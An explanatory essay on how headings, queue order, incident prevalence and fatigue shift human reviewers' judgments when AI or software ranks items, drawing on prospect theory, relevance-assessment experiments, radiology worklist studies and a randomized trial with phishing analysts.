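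The theory's value function, v(x), gives the value that a person attaches to an outcome x, measured from the reference point. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, set v(0) = 0 and assume two further properties:

- Diminishing sensitivity means that each extra unit matters less the further it is from the reference point. The curve flattens in both directions.
- Loss aversion means that losses matter more than gains of the same size. The curve is steeper below the reference point than above it.

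A common way to write such a function is

v(x) = x^α for gains, and v(x) = −λ × (−x)^α for losses

The exponent α, which is between 0 and 1, produces the flattening. The number λ measures how much more a loss counts than an equal gain. Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, combined 607 estimates of λ from 150 articles and found a mean of 1.955.

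If a reviewer has dealt with 12 of the 40 incidents in a queue, the heading could be "12 incidents resolved" or "28 left open". Both give the same information to anyone who knows the total. But if the first heading makes the reviewer count gains from zero resolved, and the second makes them count losses from zero open, the theory predicts that they will value the next resolved incident differently under each heading. The table shows these values for an illustrative α of 0.9.

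| Already resolved | "Resolved" heading | "Left open" heading, λ = 1.955 | "Left open" heading, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 40 | 1.00 | 1.22 | 0.62 |
| 12 of 40 | 0.70 | 1.26 | 0.65 |
| 39 of 40 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 1.00 |

With average loss aversion, the "left open" heading gives the reviewer more reason to continue than the "resolved" heading throughout the queue, and this advantage grows as the queue gets shorter. Without loss aversion (λ = 1), "resolved" gives more reason to continue at the start and "left open" gives more at the end, because each incident matters most near the reference point.

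The theory also predicts that the heading affects risk-taking. Suppose the reviewer can either resolve 14 of the 28 open incidents for certain or use an automatic tool that has a 50% chance of resolving all 28 and otherwise resolves none. With the same α, and without the theory's separate adjustment of probabilities, the certain option is worth 18.8 under the "resolved" heading and the tool is worth 18.5. Under the "left open" heading, the certain option is worth −21.0 and the tool −19.6, so the theory predicts that the reviewer will choose the tool. A heading that makes people work harder could therefore also make them more willing to take risky shortcuts.

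These predictions depend heavily on λ, and estimates vary. Healthcare Economist's *Kahneman and Tversky's Prospect Theory posit that individuals have loss aversion* (2024) compares the recent average with Tversky and Kahneman's figure of 2.25 and with two earlier reviews, one of which, on financial lotteries, found only 1.31. λ also varies between people. In three representative surveys of 3,000 Americans in total, with real money at stake, Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues (2024) found that about half were loss tolerant, meaning that they accepted gambles that would lose them money on average. For such people, the "left open" heading could be the less motivating one for much of the queue.

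It is also uncertain whether a heading can set the reference point. Regardless of the heading, a reviewer who usually resolves 10 incidents by lunchtime may see 12 as a gain of two, while one who usually resolves 20 may see it as a shortfall of eight. Tversky and Kahneman wrote that "no formal theory of framing is available", so prospect theory describes how people value gains and losses once they have a reference point, but not which reference point they will choose.

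The closest evidence involving AI is about advice, not rankings. Cheng, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models*, asked 162 people who reported medical training or clinical experience to answer exam questions, read an AI system's analysis, and then revise their answers if they wished. The analyses raised overall accuracy from 45.7% to 57.5%, but on average 2.81% of responses changed from right to wrong. One participant gave up a correct answer after the AI system mentioned that earwax might be causing undiagnosed hearing loss.

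Cheng and colleagues regard that explanation as consistent with loss aversion. It is also consistent with a belief that the AI system knew better, and the participants did not see the same advice without its possible losses. None of these studies compared "resolved" with "left open" on a queue ranked by AI, so the predicted effect of the heading remains a hypothesis. A company could test it by randomly assigning the two headings and recording how many incidents reviewers resolve, how often they use shortcuts and how many real incidents they close by mistake.

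## How the order of a queue shifts the reviewer's standard

A reviewer who must escalate or close each record in a queue needs a standard for how much evidence justifies escalating it. Psychologists call this standard the criterion, and it can change during a session. A reviewer might escalate an ambiguous record at nine in the morning and close an identical one at noon, even if they read both in full and saw neither rank.

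Reviewers may escalate fewer records towards the end of a sorted queue because they compare each record with the ones before it, real incidents become rarer further down, and they get tired. Part of that reduction may be correct, since there are fewer real incidents to escalate.

### Comparison with earlier items

Much of the evidence on how people compare items comes from assessors, who grade documents for relevance to a search query so that engineers can test search engines against the grades. *Relevance Assessments for Web Search Evaluation* (Sakai, Tao and Zeng, 2022) describes the early experiments. In 1988, Eisenberg and Barry gave each assessor 15 printed document descriptions on one topic, in either increasing or decreasing order of relevance, and asked for grades on a seven-point scale. The assessors avoided very high and very low grades early on, perhaps to save them for later documents,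 so they graded the best documents too low when those came first.

Huang and Wang ran a similar experiment in 2004 with sets of 5, 15, 30, 45, 60 and 75 documents. They found no effect of order in the smallest or largest set. They suggested that 75 printed documents had exhausted people, who then stopped grading carefully. If so, fatigue can hide an effect of comparison, which makes the two hard to study separately.

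Sakai and colleagues warn against applying these results to modern work. Both experiments used a single topic, and both treated the grades people gave to documents in random order as correct. A seven-point scale also makes it hard to grade the first document without having seen the others. This kind of hedging probably matters little when reviewers can only escalate or close a record, because they have no extreme grades to save for later records. It could matter more if they rate each record's severity from 1 to 10.

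In 2013, Scholer and colleagues tested more directly how early documents affect later grades. Their assessors graded 48 documents on each of three topics, using a four-level scale. The first 20 documents were of high, medium or low relevance, depending on the group, and the experimenters compared the groups' grades for the next 28. Assessors who started with low-relevance documents tended to grade later ones higher, according to Chen and colleagues, who looked for the same effect, called threshold priming, in language models. Scholer's team suggested that people form an idea of relevance from the first documents they see and adjust it when they see a wider range.

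In a queue sorted by urgency, hedging would lower the grades of the first few records, because the reviewer is keeping the top grades in reserve. Priming would lower the grades of later records, because each comes after more serious ones.

When a reviewer reads medical images, the earlier images in the queue may change how the next one looks, before the reviewer makes any judgment. Mammograms, which are X-rays of the breast, range from "fatty" to "dense" in appearance, and dense tissue can hide tumours. In *Adaptation Aftereffects in the Perception of Radiological Images*, Kompaniez, Abbey and colleagues (2013) had people look at samples of dense tissue for a minute and then judge an image halfway between the two types. The image looked more fatty than it had before, and after fatty samples it looked more dense. The effect carried over to images from different mammograms. The study had only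 six observers, including two of its co-authors and no radiologists, and they saw each test image for a quarter of a second. A radiologist who looks for longer may be less affected. Reviewers who read text would not experience this visual effect.

### 259,000 labels in two orders

Sakai and colleagues ran a much larger test of whether order changes people's judgments. They collected the top 15 results from each of 37 entries in a search competition, which gave 32,375 topic-document pairs across 160 topics, or about 202 documents per topic. They hired 24 computer science students to label the documents as highly relevant, relevant or not relevant. Eight students labelled each pair, giving 259,000 labels.

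Four of the eight students saw a topic's documents in random order, and the other four saw them in a prioritised order. The prioritised order started with the documents that the most entries had returned, and broke ties by how high the entries had ranked them. The students did not know there were two orders. The organisers of NTCIR, the Japanese evaluation programme that ran the competition, had used prioritised lists for years because they expected assessors to learn quickly what a relevant document looks like, and then to work faster and agree more.

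The test gave little support to either expectation. The average time between judgments was 14.3 to 14.7 seconds in the four prioritised sets of labels and 13.1 to 15.8 seconds in the four random ones. Agreement was also almost the same, at 0.423 for prioritised lists and 0.433 for random ones, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Students with prioritised lists tended to find their first highly relevant document sooner, but this is weak evidence about their judgment, because the prioritised order was meant to put such documents near the top.

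The order seems to have affected which documents the students favoured. Students with prioritised lists marked many more documents as relevant near the top than further down, while the random lists showed no clear trend. Sakai and colleagues suggest that documents many search systems rank high may be more relevant, or that students may overrate the documents they see early. Both could be true, and this pattern alone can't show whether one or both explain it.

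Sakai and colleagues also used each of the eight sets of labels to rank 36 of the competition entries, and compared the rankings. On one common measure of search quality, the average correlation between rankings was 0.92 for two prioritised sets and 0.89 for two random sets, but only 0.84 for a prioritised set and a random one. Every set covered the same documents, and students received the two orders at random, so the lower agreement suggests that the order changed the labels. The same gap appeared clearly on two of the other three measures. However, the 28 comparisons come from only eight sets of labels, so the significance tests probably overstate how certain the result is.

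The total number of relevant labels was about the same in both orders, so the students with prioritised lists were no stricter or more lenient overall. They did, however, favour the documents that many systems had ranked high. The labels are public, so other researchers could measure this more directly by taking the documents at the top of the prioritised lists and comparing the labels from students who saw them there with those from students who saw them at random places.

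These figures come from a corrected version of the study. Sakai, Tao and colleagues (2022), in *Corrected Evaluation Results of the NTCIR WWW-2, WWW-3, and WWW-4 English Subtasks*, explain that the programmer of the labelling software had assumed that a topic and a place in the list were enough to identify a document, but each topic had two lists. A label for the 12th document in the random list could be attached to the 12th document in the prioritised list, and every random-order label in the original data was wrong. The team found the bug two years later, when its members labelled documents themselves and examined their disagreements with hired assessors. In a similar test on an alert queue, saving each record's identifier with the decision, and not just its place, would prevent this error.

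In that later round, the judges were the people who had written the search topics. Sakai, Tao and colleagues report in *On the Ordering of Pooled Web Pages, Gold Assessments, and Bronze Assessments* that these judges also found more relevant documents near the top of prioritised lists. The researchers take this as evidence that the order does put relevant documents first, because the person who wrote a topic knows what counts as relevant. But the judges saw the documents in the same prioritised order, so they may have overrated the early ones too. The judges also made mistakes. When they reconsidered documents that they had rejected but hired assessors had accepted, they decided that almost half were relevant after all.

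Results differed more between groups of people than between orders. The topic authors took about 26 seconds per document with prioritised lists and 27 with randomly ordered ones. The two hired groups both used prioritised lists, but one took 21 seconds per document and the other 41. The paper concludes that motivation and training may matter more than order.

If a company tests a monitor against decisions by reviewers who saw items in the monitor's order, even a modest preference for highly ranked items will make the monitor seem more accurate than it is.

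### How strict the reviewer should be

The best criterion depends on prevalence. Suppose a reviewer has read a record and must decide what to do. Closing it is a mistake if it is a real incident, and escalating it is a mistake if it is harmless. The reviewer should escalate if

P(real) × cost of a miss > P(harmless) × cost of a false alarm

Both probabilities depend on prevalence and on what the reviewer has read. The strength of that evidence is its likelihood ratio, which is the chance of seeing such evidence in a real incident divided by the chance of seeing it in a harmless record. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the record is real are p ÷ (1 − p) times the likelihood ratio, where p is the prevalence. Putting this into the inequality gives the best criterion:

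escalate if likelihood ratio > (1 − p) ÷ p × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

In the 200-flag case, 7 of the first 40 records are real incidents, as are 3 of the other 160. Suppose the reviewer reads all 200, and a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm.

| Part of the queue | Prevalence | Best criterion |
|---|---|---|
| First 40 | 7/40 = 17.5% | (33 ÷ 7) ÷ 20 = 0.24 |
| Other 160 | 3/160 = 1.9% | (157 ÷ 3) ÷ 20 = 2.6 |
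| All 200 in random order | 10/200 = 5% | (190 ÷ 10) ÷ 20 = 0.95 |

Escalation becomes worthwhile at the same probability throughout the queue, about 4.8% (1 ÷ 21). The first 40 records start above that level, so the reviewer should escalate by default and close a record only if its contents are at least four times as likely to come from a harmless record as from a real incident. The other 160 start below it, so the reviewer should close by default and escalate only if the contents are at least 2.6 times as likely to come from a real incident as from a harmless record.

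Signal detection theory, the standard model of such decisions, relates these criteria to misses and false alarms. In the simplest version, the amount of suspicious evidence in a record follows a bell curve, and the curve for real incidents has the same width as the curve for harmless records but a higher mean. The distance between the two means, in standard deviations, is called d′ ("d-prime") and measures discrimination, or how well the reviewer can tell the two kinds of record apart. A stricter criterion reduces false alarms and increases misses, but leaves d′ unchanged.

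If d′ is 2, a reviewer who uses the best criterion for each group misses about 4% of real incidents in the first 40 records and about 30% in the other 160. The next table compares the best criterion for those 160 records with two others, counting each miss as equal to 20 false alarms.

| Criterion in the other 160 | False alarms (of 157) | Missed incidents (of 3) | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24, as in the first 40 | 61 | 0.1 | 64 |
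| 2.6, the best for this part | 11 | 0.9 | 29 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 36 |

A reviewer who never tightens the criterion finds nearly every incident but sends colleagues 61 false alarms, while one who tightens it too far misses more than half of the incidents. Because incidents are rarer further down the queue, some tightening is justified, and a higher miss rate there does not by itself show that the reviewer's judgment is distorted. It is distorted if the reviewer tightens the criterion more than the lower prevalence justifies or becomes worse at telling incidents from other items.

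The calculation assumes that the ranking and the reviewer's own reading provide separate evidence, but often they don't. If the monitor ranked a record 150th because its text looked harmless, and the reviewer finds the same text harmless, the reviewer has only one piece of evidence. A reviewer who applies the stricter criterion and also gives the text its full weight counts that evidence twice and will close too many records. The best criterion for the lower part is then below 2.6, by an amount that depends on how much the two kinds of evidence overlap.

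Reviewers also have to learn how common incidents are, usually from experience. In the lower 160 records, a reviewer reads about 39 harmless records on average before the first incident. After that many in a row, they could easily conclude that no incidents are left.

### The same mammograms at two prevalences

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether experts miss more cancers when cancers are rare. They added 100 mammograms, half of which showed a cancer, to an urban hospital's normal screening work over nine months, which raised the prevalence of cancer only from about 0.3% to about 1%. Each case went to one of 14 radiologists, who believed it belonged to a real patient. Nine months after the last of these readings, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in a laboratory session of about three hours, where the prevalence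 was 50%.

| | Clinic (about 1% cancers) | Laboratory (50% cancers) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| False alarms | 20% | 27% |

The difference in missed cancers was statistically significant, unlike the difference in false alarms. In the laboratory, all six radiologists found the same seven of the 15 cancers that the clinic had missed, and at least one of them found each of the other eight, so the signs were visible to at least some experts.

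The two settings differed in more than prevalence. In the laboratory, the radiologists knew that they were in a study and that their decisions would not affect any patient. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation can't explain the result, since radiologists should try harder when they think a patient is real. But radiologists in the laboratory may have been readier to report a doubtful shadow because no woman would have to come back for more tests. An experiment that varied only prevalence would be hard to run, because it would require either thousands of normal mammograms in the laboratory or so many cancers in the clinic that radiologists would notice.

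Applying the signal detection model to these rates gives a criterion of about 0.6 in the laboratory and 1.2 in the clinic, so the radiologists became about twice as strict. The consequences of errors surely differed between the two settings, because a missed cancer in the laboratory harms nobody. Had they been the same, the formula would give a criterion 99 times as strict at 1% prevalence as at 50%, and the radiologists would have tightened theirs far too little. At a prevalence of 1%, a criterion of 1.2 would be right if missing one cancer were as bad as about 80 false alarms, so the miss rate of 30% is too high only if a miss is worse than that. Evans and colleagues accept that caution about rare events is usually sensible, but doubt that it suits a task like cancer screening.

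The model also gives a lower d′ in the clinic, 1.4 against 1.8, but with only 100 cases, chance could explain the difference. A laboratory study by Gur and colleagues, which Evans and her co-authors cite, found that prevalence did not change how well radiologists told normal and abnormal cases apart.

Discrimination could still suffer if low prevalence makes people stop looking sooner. *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time* (Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues, 2014) describes a theory by Wolfe and colleagues in which a person has two thresholds, one for reporting a suspicious spot and one for giving up the search. In this theory, people demand more evidence before reporting and spend less time searching when targets are rare. A reviewer of AI transcripts who gives up early could close a 300-message record after 50 messages and miss an incident at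 message 200, however lenient their criterion was.

Experiments with simulated baggage screening support the idea that people learn these thresholds as they go. Untrained screeners missed more targets as the session went on when only 2% of bags contained one, but not when targets were common. The evidence from radiology is less consistent. One study of chest X-rays found no effect of varying prevalence from 2% to 28%, a range that includes most of the difference between the two parts of the 200-flag queue.

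### Position in a reading batch

Psychologists have studied how time affects detection since the Second World War, when they noticed that radar operators detected fewer targets as a half-hour session went on. The largest study of this question in radiology comes from Norway's national breast screening programme, where two radiologists read each woman's images independently. Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021), in *Does it matter for the radiologists’ performance*, analysed 2,937,312 readings of mammograms by 148 radiologists between 2012 and 2018. They defined a batch as the readings a radiologist did without a break of 15 minutes or more.

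In the raw data, radiologists marked as suspicious 93.2% of the cancers among the first three cases in a batch, but only 83.7% of those after the 66th case. The share of healthy women they cleared rose from 93.4% to 96.5%. The cancer figures include only cancers that at least one of the two radiologists marked, so the true miss rates were higher.

Cancers were also more common at the start of a batch, at about 7.7 per 1,000 readings in the first three places and 4.5 per 1,000 after the 66th, so this may not be a large effect of fatigue. Radiologists were supposed to read the images in the order the women had come for screening. Backmann and colleagues think that staff sometimes told them about suspicious cases, which they then read first. If so, some batches were in effect queues with the most urgent cases at the top. Staff are also more likely to mention an obvious cancer than a faint one,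 so the early cancers may have been easier to see.

The main analysis therefore left out the first three places and adjusted for time of day, day of the week and differences between radiologists.

| Place in the batch | Cancers marked as suspicious | Healthy women marked as suspicious | Median reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 88.6% | 5.2% | 35 seconds |
| 60 | 87.7% | 4.8% | 27 seconds |
| 150 | 85.9% | 4.1% | 23 seconds |

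The remaining effect is small. Between places 10 and 150, the share of cancers that a radiologist marked fell by 2.7 percentage points, or about one more missed cancer per 8,500 readings. The other radiologist would catch some of those. The separate estimate of missed cancers per 1,000 readings showed only a slight rise that was not statistically significant.

Radiologists made fewer correct and false positive decisions later in the queue, which suggests that they applied a stricter criterion. In the signal detection model, d′, which measures how well they can distinguish cancer from its absence, is about 2.8 at both place 10 and place 150, while the criterion rises from 1.8 to 2.5. If tiredness had stopped them from seeing the signs of cancer, d′ should have fallen. Backmann and colleagues attribute only 17% of the fall in correctly marked cancers to faster reading.

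The change in prevalence justifies little of this tightening. The adjusted cancer rate fell from about 4.6 per 1,000 at place 10 to 4.4 at place 150, which would justify a criterion about 6% stricter. The rest looks like distortion, although it's unclear from the data whether the radiologists were too lenient early in the batch or too strict later. Backmann and colleagues suggest that expectations may be partly responsible. After reading a hundred healthy cases in a row, which is common when fewer than one woman in 200 has cancer, a radiologist may expect the next case to be healthy too. The contrast could be stronger if the radiologist sees several cancers at the start and almost none afterwards.

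Taylor-Phillips and colleagues studied the effect of time by re-analysing six earlier experiments with a much higher prevalence. Between 41% and 76% of the cases were abnormal, and readers saw 27 to 100 cases in a session. The share of abnormal cases that readers found fell by 41 percentage points over a session of 100 chest CT scans and by 8 points over 100 chest X-rays. Over 60 bone X-rays, the share of fractures they found hardly changed, but they cleared more of the normal images. Two experiments with shorter sessions showed no such shift, and readers of 27 mammograms improved.

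Half of the CT scans were abnormal, so a shortage of abnormal scans can't explain why readers found so few of them late in the session. Time spent on the task is a more likely cause. But most of these experiments showed the cases in only a few orders, so the later cases may also have been harder. The readers also knew they were in an experiment, and may have paid less attention towards the end than they would with real patients.

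### Separating the three processes

When a reviewer works down a queue sorted by urgency, all three processes change together. The table compares this with the same queue in reverse order.

| Process | Most serious first | Least serious first |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Later records look milder | Later records look more serious |
| Prevalence | The reviewer becomes stricter | The reviewer becomes more lenient |
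| Fatigue | The reviewer misses more late on | The reviewer misses more late on |

In the usual order, fatigue, comparison and prevalence would each reduce escalations towards the end of the queue, so a drop doesn't show which is responsible. The records also change, since incidents that a monitor ranks low often have fainter signs. Reversing the queue would help to separate fatigue from the other two, but comparison and prevalence would still change escalations in the same direction.

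An experiment could separate all three by giving every reviewer the same test records after different opening records. For example, each reviewer could read 120 opening records and then 20 test records, half of which are known incidents. The test records would come in random order, without ranks or scores, so that trust in the ranking could not affect the result. The experimenter would vary three things at random:

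- The incidents among the opening records are either severe or mild, with the same number in both cases. This tests comparison.
- Either 5% or 20% of the opening records are incidents. This tests prevalence.
- Reviewers start the test records either immediately or after an hour's break. This tests fatigue.

A break is a better way to vary fatigue than a longer opening, because reading more records would also teach reviewers more about the prevalence. However, the break could weaken their memory of the opening records. If it did, severity would have less effect after the break, and the experiment could detect this because it includes all eight combinations.

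The experimenter should tell all participants that half of the test records are real incidents. The opening records then give no information about how common incidents are in the test, so any effect they have on decisions is distortion.

The analysis has to count decisions on real incidents and harmless records separately. Reviewers have become stricter if they escalate fewer of both, but are getting worse at telling the two apart if they escalate fewer incidents and more harmless records. Detecting a fall in escalations from 50% to 40% would take about 390 decisions on each side of a comparison. Forty reviewers with 20 test records each would provide roughly that many, because every reviewer counts towards all three comparisons. The experiment would need more reviewers than this because decisions by the same person tend to be similar, and more still to study incidents and harmless records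 separately.

A company without that many reviewers could adapt the hospital study by planting records with known answers at random places in its normal queue. Evans and colleagues suggest that hospitals could do this routinely to check their miss rates. Random placement would let the company measure how much more often its reviewers miss incidents late in the queue, but the company couldn't tell which of the three processes was responsible. The planted incidents would have to be rare, as they were in the hospital study, or they would change how often reviewers expect to see an incident.

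## What reordering does, compared with flags and verdicts

A system can show reviewers which items are urgent by sorting the queue, interrupting them with a pop-up, marking an item without moving it, or stating a verdict with reasons. All four methods can convey the same information, but they require reviewers to do different things.

| Delivery | What the reviewer sees | What has to happen for an urgent item to be read early |
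|---|---|---|
| Pop-up | A message on the screen | The reviewer notices it, finds the item and opens it out of turn |
| Mark in the list | A flag beside the item, in its old place | The reviewer notices the flag and skips ahead |
| Changed order | The item near the top | The reviewer carries on reading from the top |
| Verdict with reasons | A conclusion and an explanation, often on the item's own page | Nothing changes unless the order does too |

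Suppose ten scans are waiting, each takes five minutes to read, and the last one shows bleeding in the brain. That scan will wait 45 minutes. If the software flags such scans with a pop-up and radiologists act on one pop-up in ten, the average wait falls only to 40.5 minutes. If the software moves the scan to the top of the list instead, the radiologist reads it immediately, even without knowing why it is there.

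The other nine scans then wait five minutes longer each, or 45 minutes in total. Reordering moves the waiting from some items to others, which is worthwhile if the system has picked the right ones. It doesn't reduce the total waiting unless it also makes people read faster.

### Waiting times in hospitals

*Active Reprioritization of the Reading Worklist Using Artificial Intelligence* (O'Neill, Xi and colleagues, 2020) reports an early comparison from a Texas hospital that used a commercial algorithm to detect bleeding inside the skull on head CT scans. The study covered the algorithm's introduction between September 2017 and March 2019. The hospital first showed the results in a pop-up on a side monitor, then marked scans in the reading list, and finally moved the marked scans up the list. The researchers compared waiting times in each phase with earlier records, adjusting for the state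 of the queue.

*Should Artificial Intelligence Tell Radiologists Which Study to Read Next?* (Bhalla and O'Connor, 2021), a commentary on the study, discusses the contrast between flagging scans and reordering them. The pop-up and the mark had no detectable effect on how long scans waited (p > 0.99) or on the total time to a report (p = 0.6). After the hospital changed the order, scans the algorithm had flagged waited 12.02 minutes on average, and unflagged ones waited 15.45.

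That gap of 3.4 minutes compares flagged and unflagged scans from the same period, so it overstates how much sooner radiologists opened the flagged ones than they would have without reordering. Moving some scans up makes the others wait longer, which also widens the gap. If one scan in five was flagged and total waiting time stayed the same, radiologists opened flagged scans about 2.7 minutes sooner and the others about 0.7 minutes later. The figure of 15.45 is also slightly uncertain, because it lies outside its published confidence interval (15.07 to 15.38), and Stempniak's *Artificial intelligence prioritizes radiologists’ CT work list, reducing turnaround and wait times* gives it as 15.75.

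The phases came one after another, so radiologists had more experience with the algorithm by the time the order changed. Still, we would expect this result if busy people keep reading from the top and seldom stop to look for a marked scan. Stempniak reports that O'Neill and colleagues concluded that the main bottleneck is the time a scan spends waiting in the list. A pop-up can shorten that time only if someone leaves their place in the list to respond to it.

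A later study of a pop-up also found no gain. Savage and colleagues compared 9,954 head scans from two periods in 2021, one without AI and one in which a commercial system displayed a pop-up for suspected bleeding. The study took place at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, according to Radiology Business' *AI triage system fails to improve radiologist performance or turnaround times*. AuntMinnie's *Does AI actually improve radiologists' diagnostic performance for ICH?* gives the average time for reports on scans with bleeding as 147.1 minutes without the system and 149.9 minutes with it (p = 0.11). Reports took almost two and a half hours, so there was probably time to save, and a short queue is unlikely to explain the null result.

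The pop-ups didn't make radiologists more accurate either. They found 98.6% of bleeds without the system and 98.9% with it, but the share of healthy scans they correctly cleared fell from 99.8% to 99.3%. That would raise false alarms from about two to seven per 1,000 healthy scans. The change is small, and the scans with and without the system came from different months, but because the pop-ups saved no time, they had little benefit to offset even a small increase in false alarms.

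A much larger body of evidence supports this. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* (Yi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a review by Momin and colleagues of 38 studies of AI systems that prioritise scans. Systems that reordered the reading list cut the time to a report by 43.7%, compared with 7.6% for systems that only sent a notification (p < 0.01).

The two percentages come from different studies, so part of the gap could reflect differences between the hospitals rather than in how the AI's results were delivered. A hospital with a long backlog has more to gain from any system, and may also be more willing to let software change the order. Yi and colleagues add that most of the evidence on AI in radiology comes from single hospitals looking back at their own records. The Texas comparison is smaller, but it used the same hospital and algorithm throughout and showed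 the same difference. Together, these results are good evidence that reordering shortens waits more than notifications do, but much weaker evidence for any particular percentage.

### Why the savings range from minutes to hours

Reordering saves an item only the time it would otherwise have spent waiting. In Texas, reordering saved the most time for scans that doctors had ordered as routine, because these started with the lowest priority. A scan ordered as an emergency is already near the top, so reordering can't move it up much.

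Other hospitals report the same pattern. Ginat (2021), in *Implementation of Machine Learning Software on the Radiology Worklist*, looked at 8,723 head scans, including 1,829 that software had flagged. For emergency patients, flagged and unflagged scans did not differ significantly in how long they waited for a radiologist to open them.

In *Advanced machine learning in action* (Arbabshirani, Fornwalt and colleagues, 2018), a model upgraded routine head scans to the most urgent category for three months. According to *Machine Learning Applications in the Neuro ICU*, it upgraded 60 patients' scans, and the median time to diagnosis was 19 minutes for those scans and 512 minutes for routine scans, which came from different patients. The gap could be this large because routine scans had been waiting more than eight hours.

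Reordering seems to change when radiologists start on a scan but not how long they spend on it. Applied Radiology's *Worklist Prioritized by AI Reduces CT Report Turnaround and Wait Times* describes a study by Batra and colleagues of scans for blood clots in the lungs. They compared the same six months of the year before and after the hospital introduced software that moved suspected clots to the top of the list. For patients who did have a clot, the wait fell from 33.4 to 21.4 minutes, while reading and reporting took 26.5 minutes before and 26.3 after. Rushing the scans at the top might have reduced accuracy. The similar reading times suggest that radiologists didn't rush, but don't prove that accuracy stayed the same.

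### Sorted X-rays with drafted reports

A more recent study reports far larger time savings, but most of them can't have come from the order. In *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times*, Sridharan, Png and colleagues (2026) had eight radiologists at a Singapore hospital report on 1,054 chest X-rays twice. The first time, the radiologists worked without AI and in order of arrival. After a four-week break, they reported on the same X-rays in an order set by AI, from critical to normal, using a tool that listed the AI's findings and drafted each report.

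The average time from the start of a session to a finished report fell from 876 minutes to 82. Sridharan and colleagues say they can't separate the effect of sorting from that of drafting, because they introduced both at once. But the results for different kinds of X-ray give some idea of the separate effects.

| X-rays | Median time to report, no AI | Median time to report, with AI | Median time spent on each, no AI | Median time spent on each, with AI |
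|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical (28) | 563 min | 19 min | 3 min | 1.9 min |
| Normal (415) | 672 min | 64 min | 2 min | 12 seconds |

The time to a report for normal X-rays fell by 90%, even though sorting put them behind all the others. Sorting alone would have made them wait longer, so faster reporting of the X-rays ahead of them must explain part of the drop.

Spending less time on each X-ray doesn't fully explain the shorter waits. The average time spent on an X-ray fell by 77%, but the median wait fell by 94%, from 687 minutes to 42. If each wait consisted only of time spent on earlier X-rays, the two should have fallen by similar amounts. A likely reason they didn't is that the first session was live hospital work, with X-rays arriving throughout the day, while the second used a saved set. Meetings and other interruptions may also have contributed.

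The best evidence about the effect of the order comes from comparing critical and normal X-rays within each session. Without AI, the time to a report didn't differ significantly between the two. With AI, radiologists finished the typical critical X-ray 45 minutes before the typical normal one. Sorting should have roughly this effect, but there were only 28 critical X-rays.

Radiologists using the drafting tool spent a median of 12 seconds on an X-ray that it had classed as normal, a tenth of the time they had spent before. They removed at least one of the tool's findings in 46.7% of cases, but added one that it had not flagged in only 3.1%. Sridharan and colleagues take this as a sign that the radiologists stayed alert. The removals show that they checked the findings the tool reported, but it is unclear whether they also looked properly for what it had missed, because the study didn't measure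 accuracy.

### A trial with security analysts

The most direct test of order against verdicts comes from email security. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) tested a Microsoft product that sorts emails employees reported as possible phishing, meaning messages that try to trick people into giving away passwords or opening harmful files. Bono works for Microsoft.

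The trial recruited 167 professional security analysts from outside the company and assigned them at random to three groups:

- 52 controls saw their emails in random order, with no mention of AI.
- 59 analysts saw the emails that the AI agent considered malicious first, but did not know that an AI agent had set the order.
- 56 analysts saw the same kind of order, along with the agent's verdict on each email and a short written reason.

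Each analyst had to classify 25 real emails as malicious or not, and could not return to earlier ones. The emails came from a pool of 93 that Microsoft employees had reported, and experts judged 11 of the 93 to be malicious. The agent had classified all 93 correctly, so Bono introduced mistakes by switching the verdict on some emails and attaching a plausible false reason.

In the two sorted queues, four of the first five emails were malicious, and the other was a harmless one that the agent had wrongly flagged. The remaining 20 were harmless except for one malicious email that the agent had wrongly cleared. The third group learned in advance that about 80% of the agent's "malicious" verdicts and about 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts were correct. Analysts earned four points for recognising a malicious email and one for recognising a harmless email, and their pay depended on both points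 and speed.

This design is stronger than that of any of the hospital studies. It used random assignment, experienced people, and real emails with known answers, and comparisons with the middle group can in principle separate the effect of the order from that of the verdicts. Bono excluded 13 people who scored below 40%, which can make the groups less comparable, but reports that this didn't affect the general results.

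### What the gain in speed measures

Bono's headline result is that analysts with the agent found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as the controls. This figure doesn't describe what happened in the trial, where all three groups read all 25 emails. It describes what would happen under a rule that the product followed at the time, which was to close every email that the agent considered harmless without showing it to anyone. Bono calculated the effect of this rule by counting only the analysts' work on the emails that the agent had flagged:

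malicious emails found per minute = (share of flagged emails that are malicious × share of those that analysts recognise) ÷ minutes per flagged email

The 6.5 figure also assumes an agent that makes no mistakes. The agent made none on the 93 emails, but only 11 of those were malicious, and in Microsoft's larger internal samples its precision and recall were both near 80%. With those values, the gain falls to 5.0 times. If the share of malicious emails is also 20%, instead of the 12% in the pool, the gain falls to 3.1 times.

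The formula includes precision but not recall, so an agent that wrongly cleared half of all malicious emails would score the same as one that cleared none, if their flags were equally reliable. A company that judged the product only by this score would not notice the missed attacks.

Bono credits about 83% of the gain to the agent's ability to prioritise the queue, and the other 17% to its verdicts and reasons. The 83% comes from applying the closing rule to the group that saw the silent order, so it measures the benefit of not reading 20 of the 25 emails. An analyst who reads only the flagged emails gets this benefit whatever order they come in.

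The 17% figure comes from a fairer comparison, because both groups had the same order and only one saw verdicts. The comparison doesn't show whether the verdict or the written reason helped, since the analysts who saw verdicts always received written reasons too.

For an analyst who reads every email, reordering alone doesn't reduce the number to read, but it brings the malicious ones forward. In a random queue of 25, an average of 12 emails come before any given malicious one. In the agent's order, an average of two come before each of the four correctly flagged emails and 14.5 before the wrongly cleared one, which averages 4.5 across all five. At the controls' pace of about 2.3 minutes per email, the analyst would reach a given malicious email after about 10 minutes on average instead of 27.

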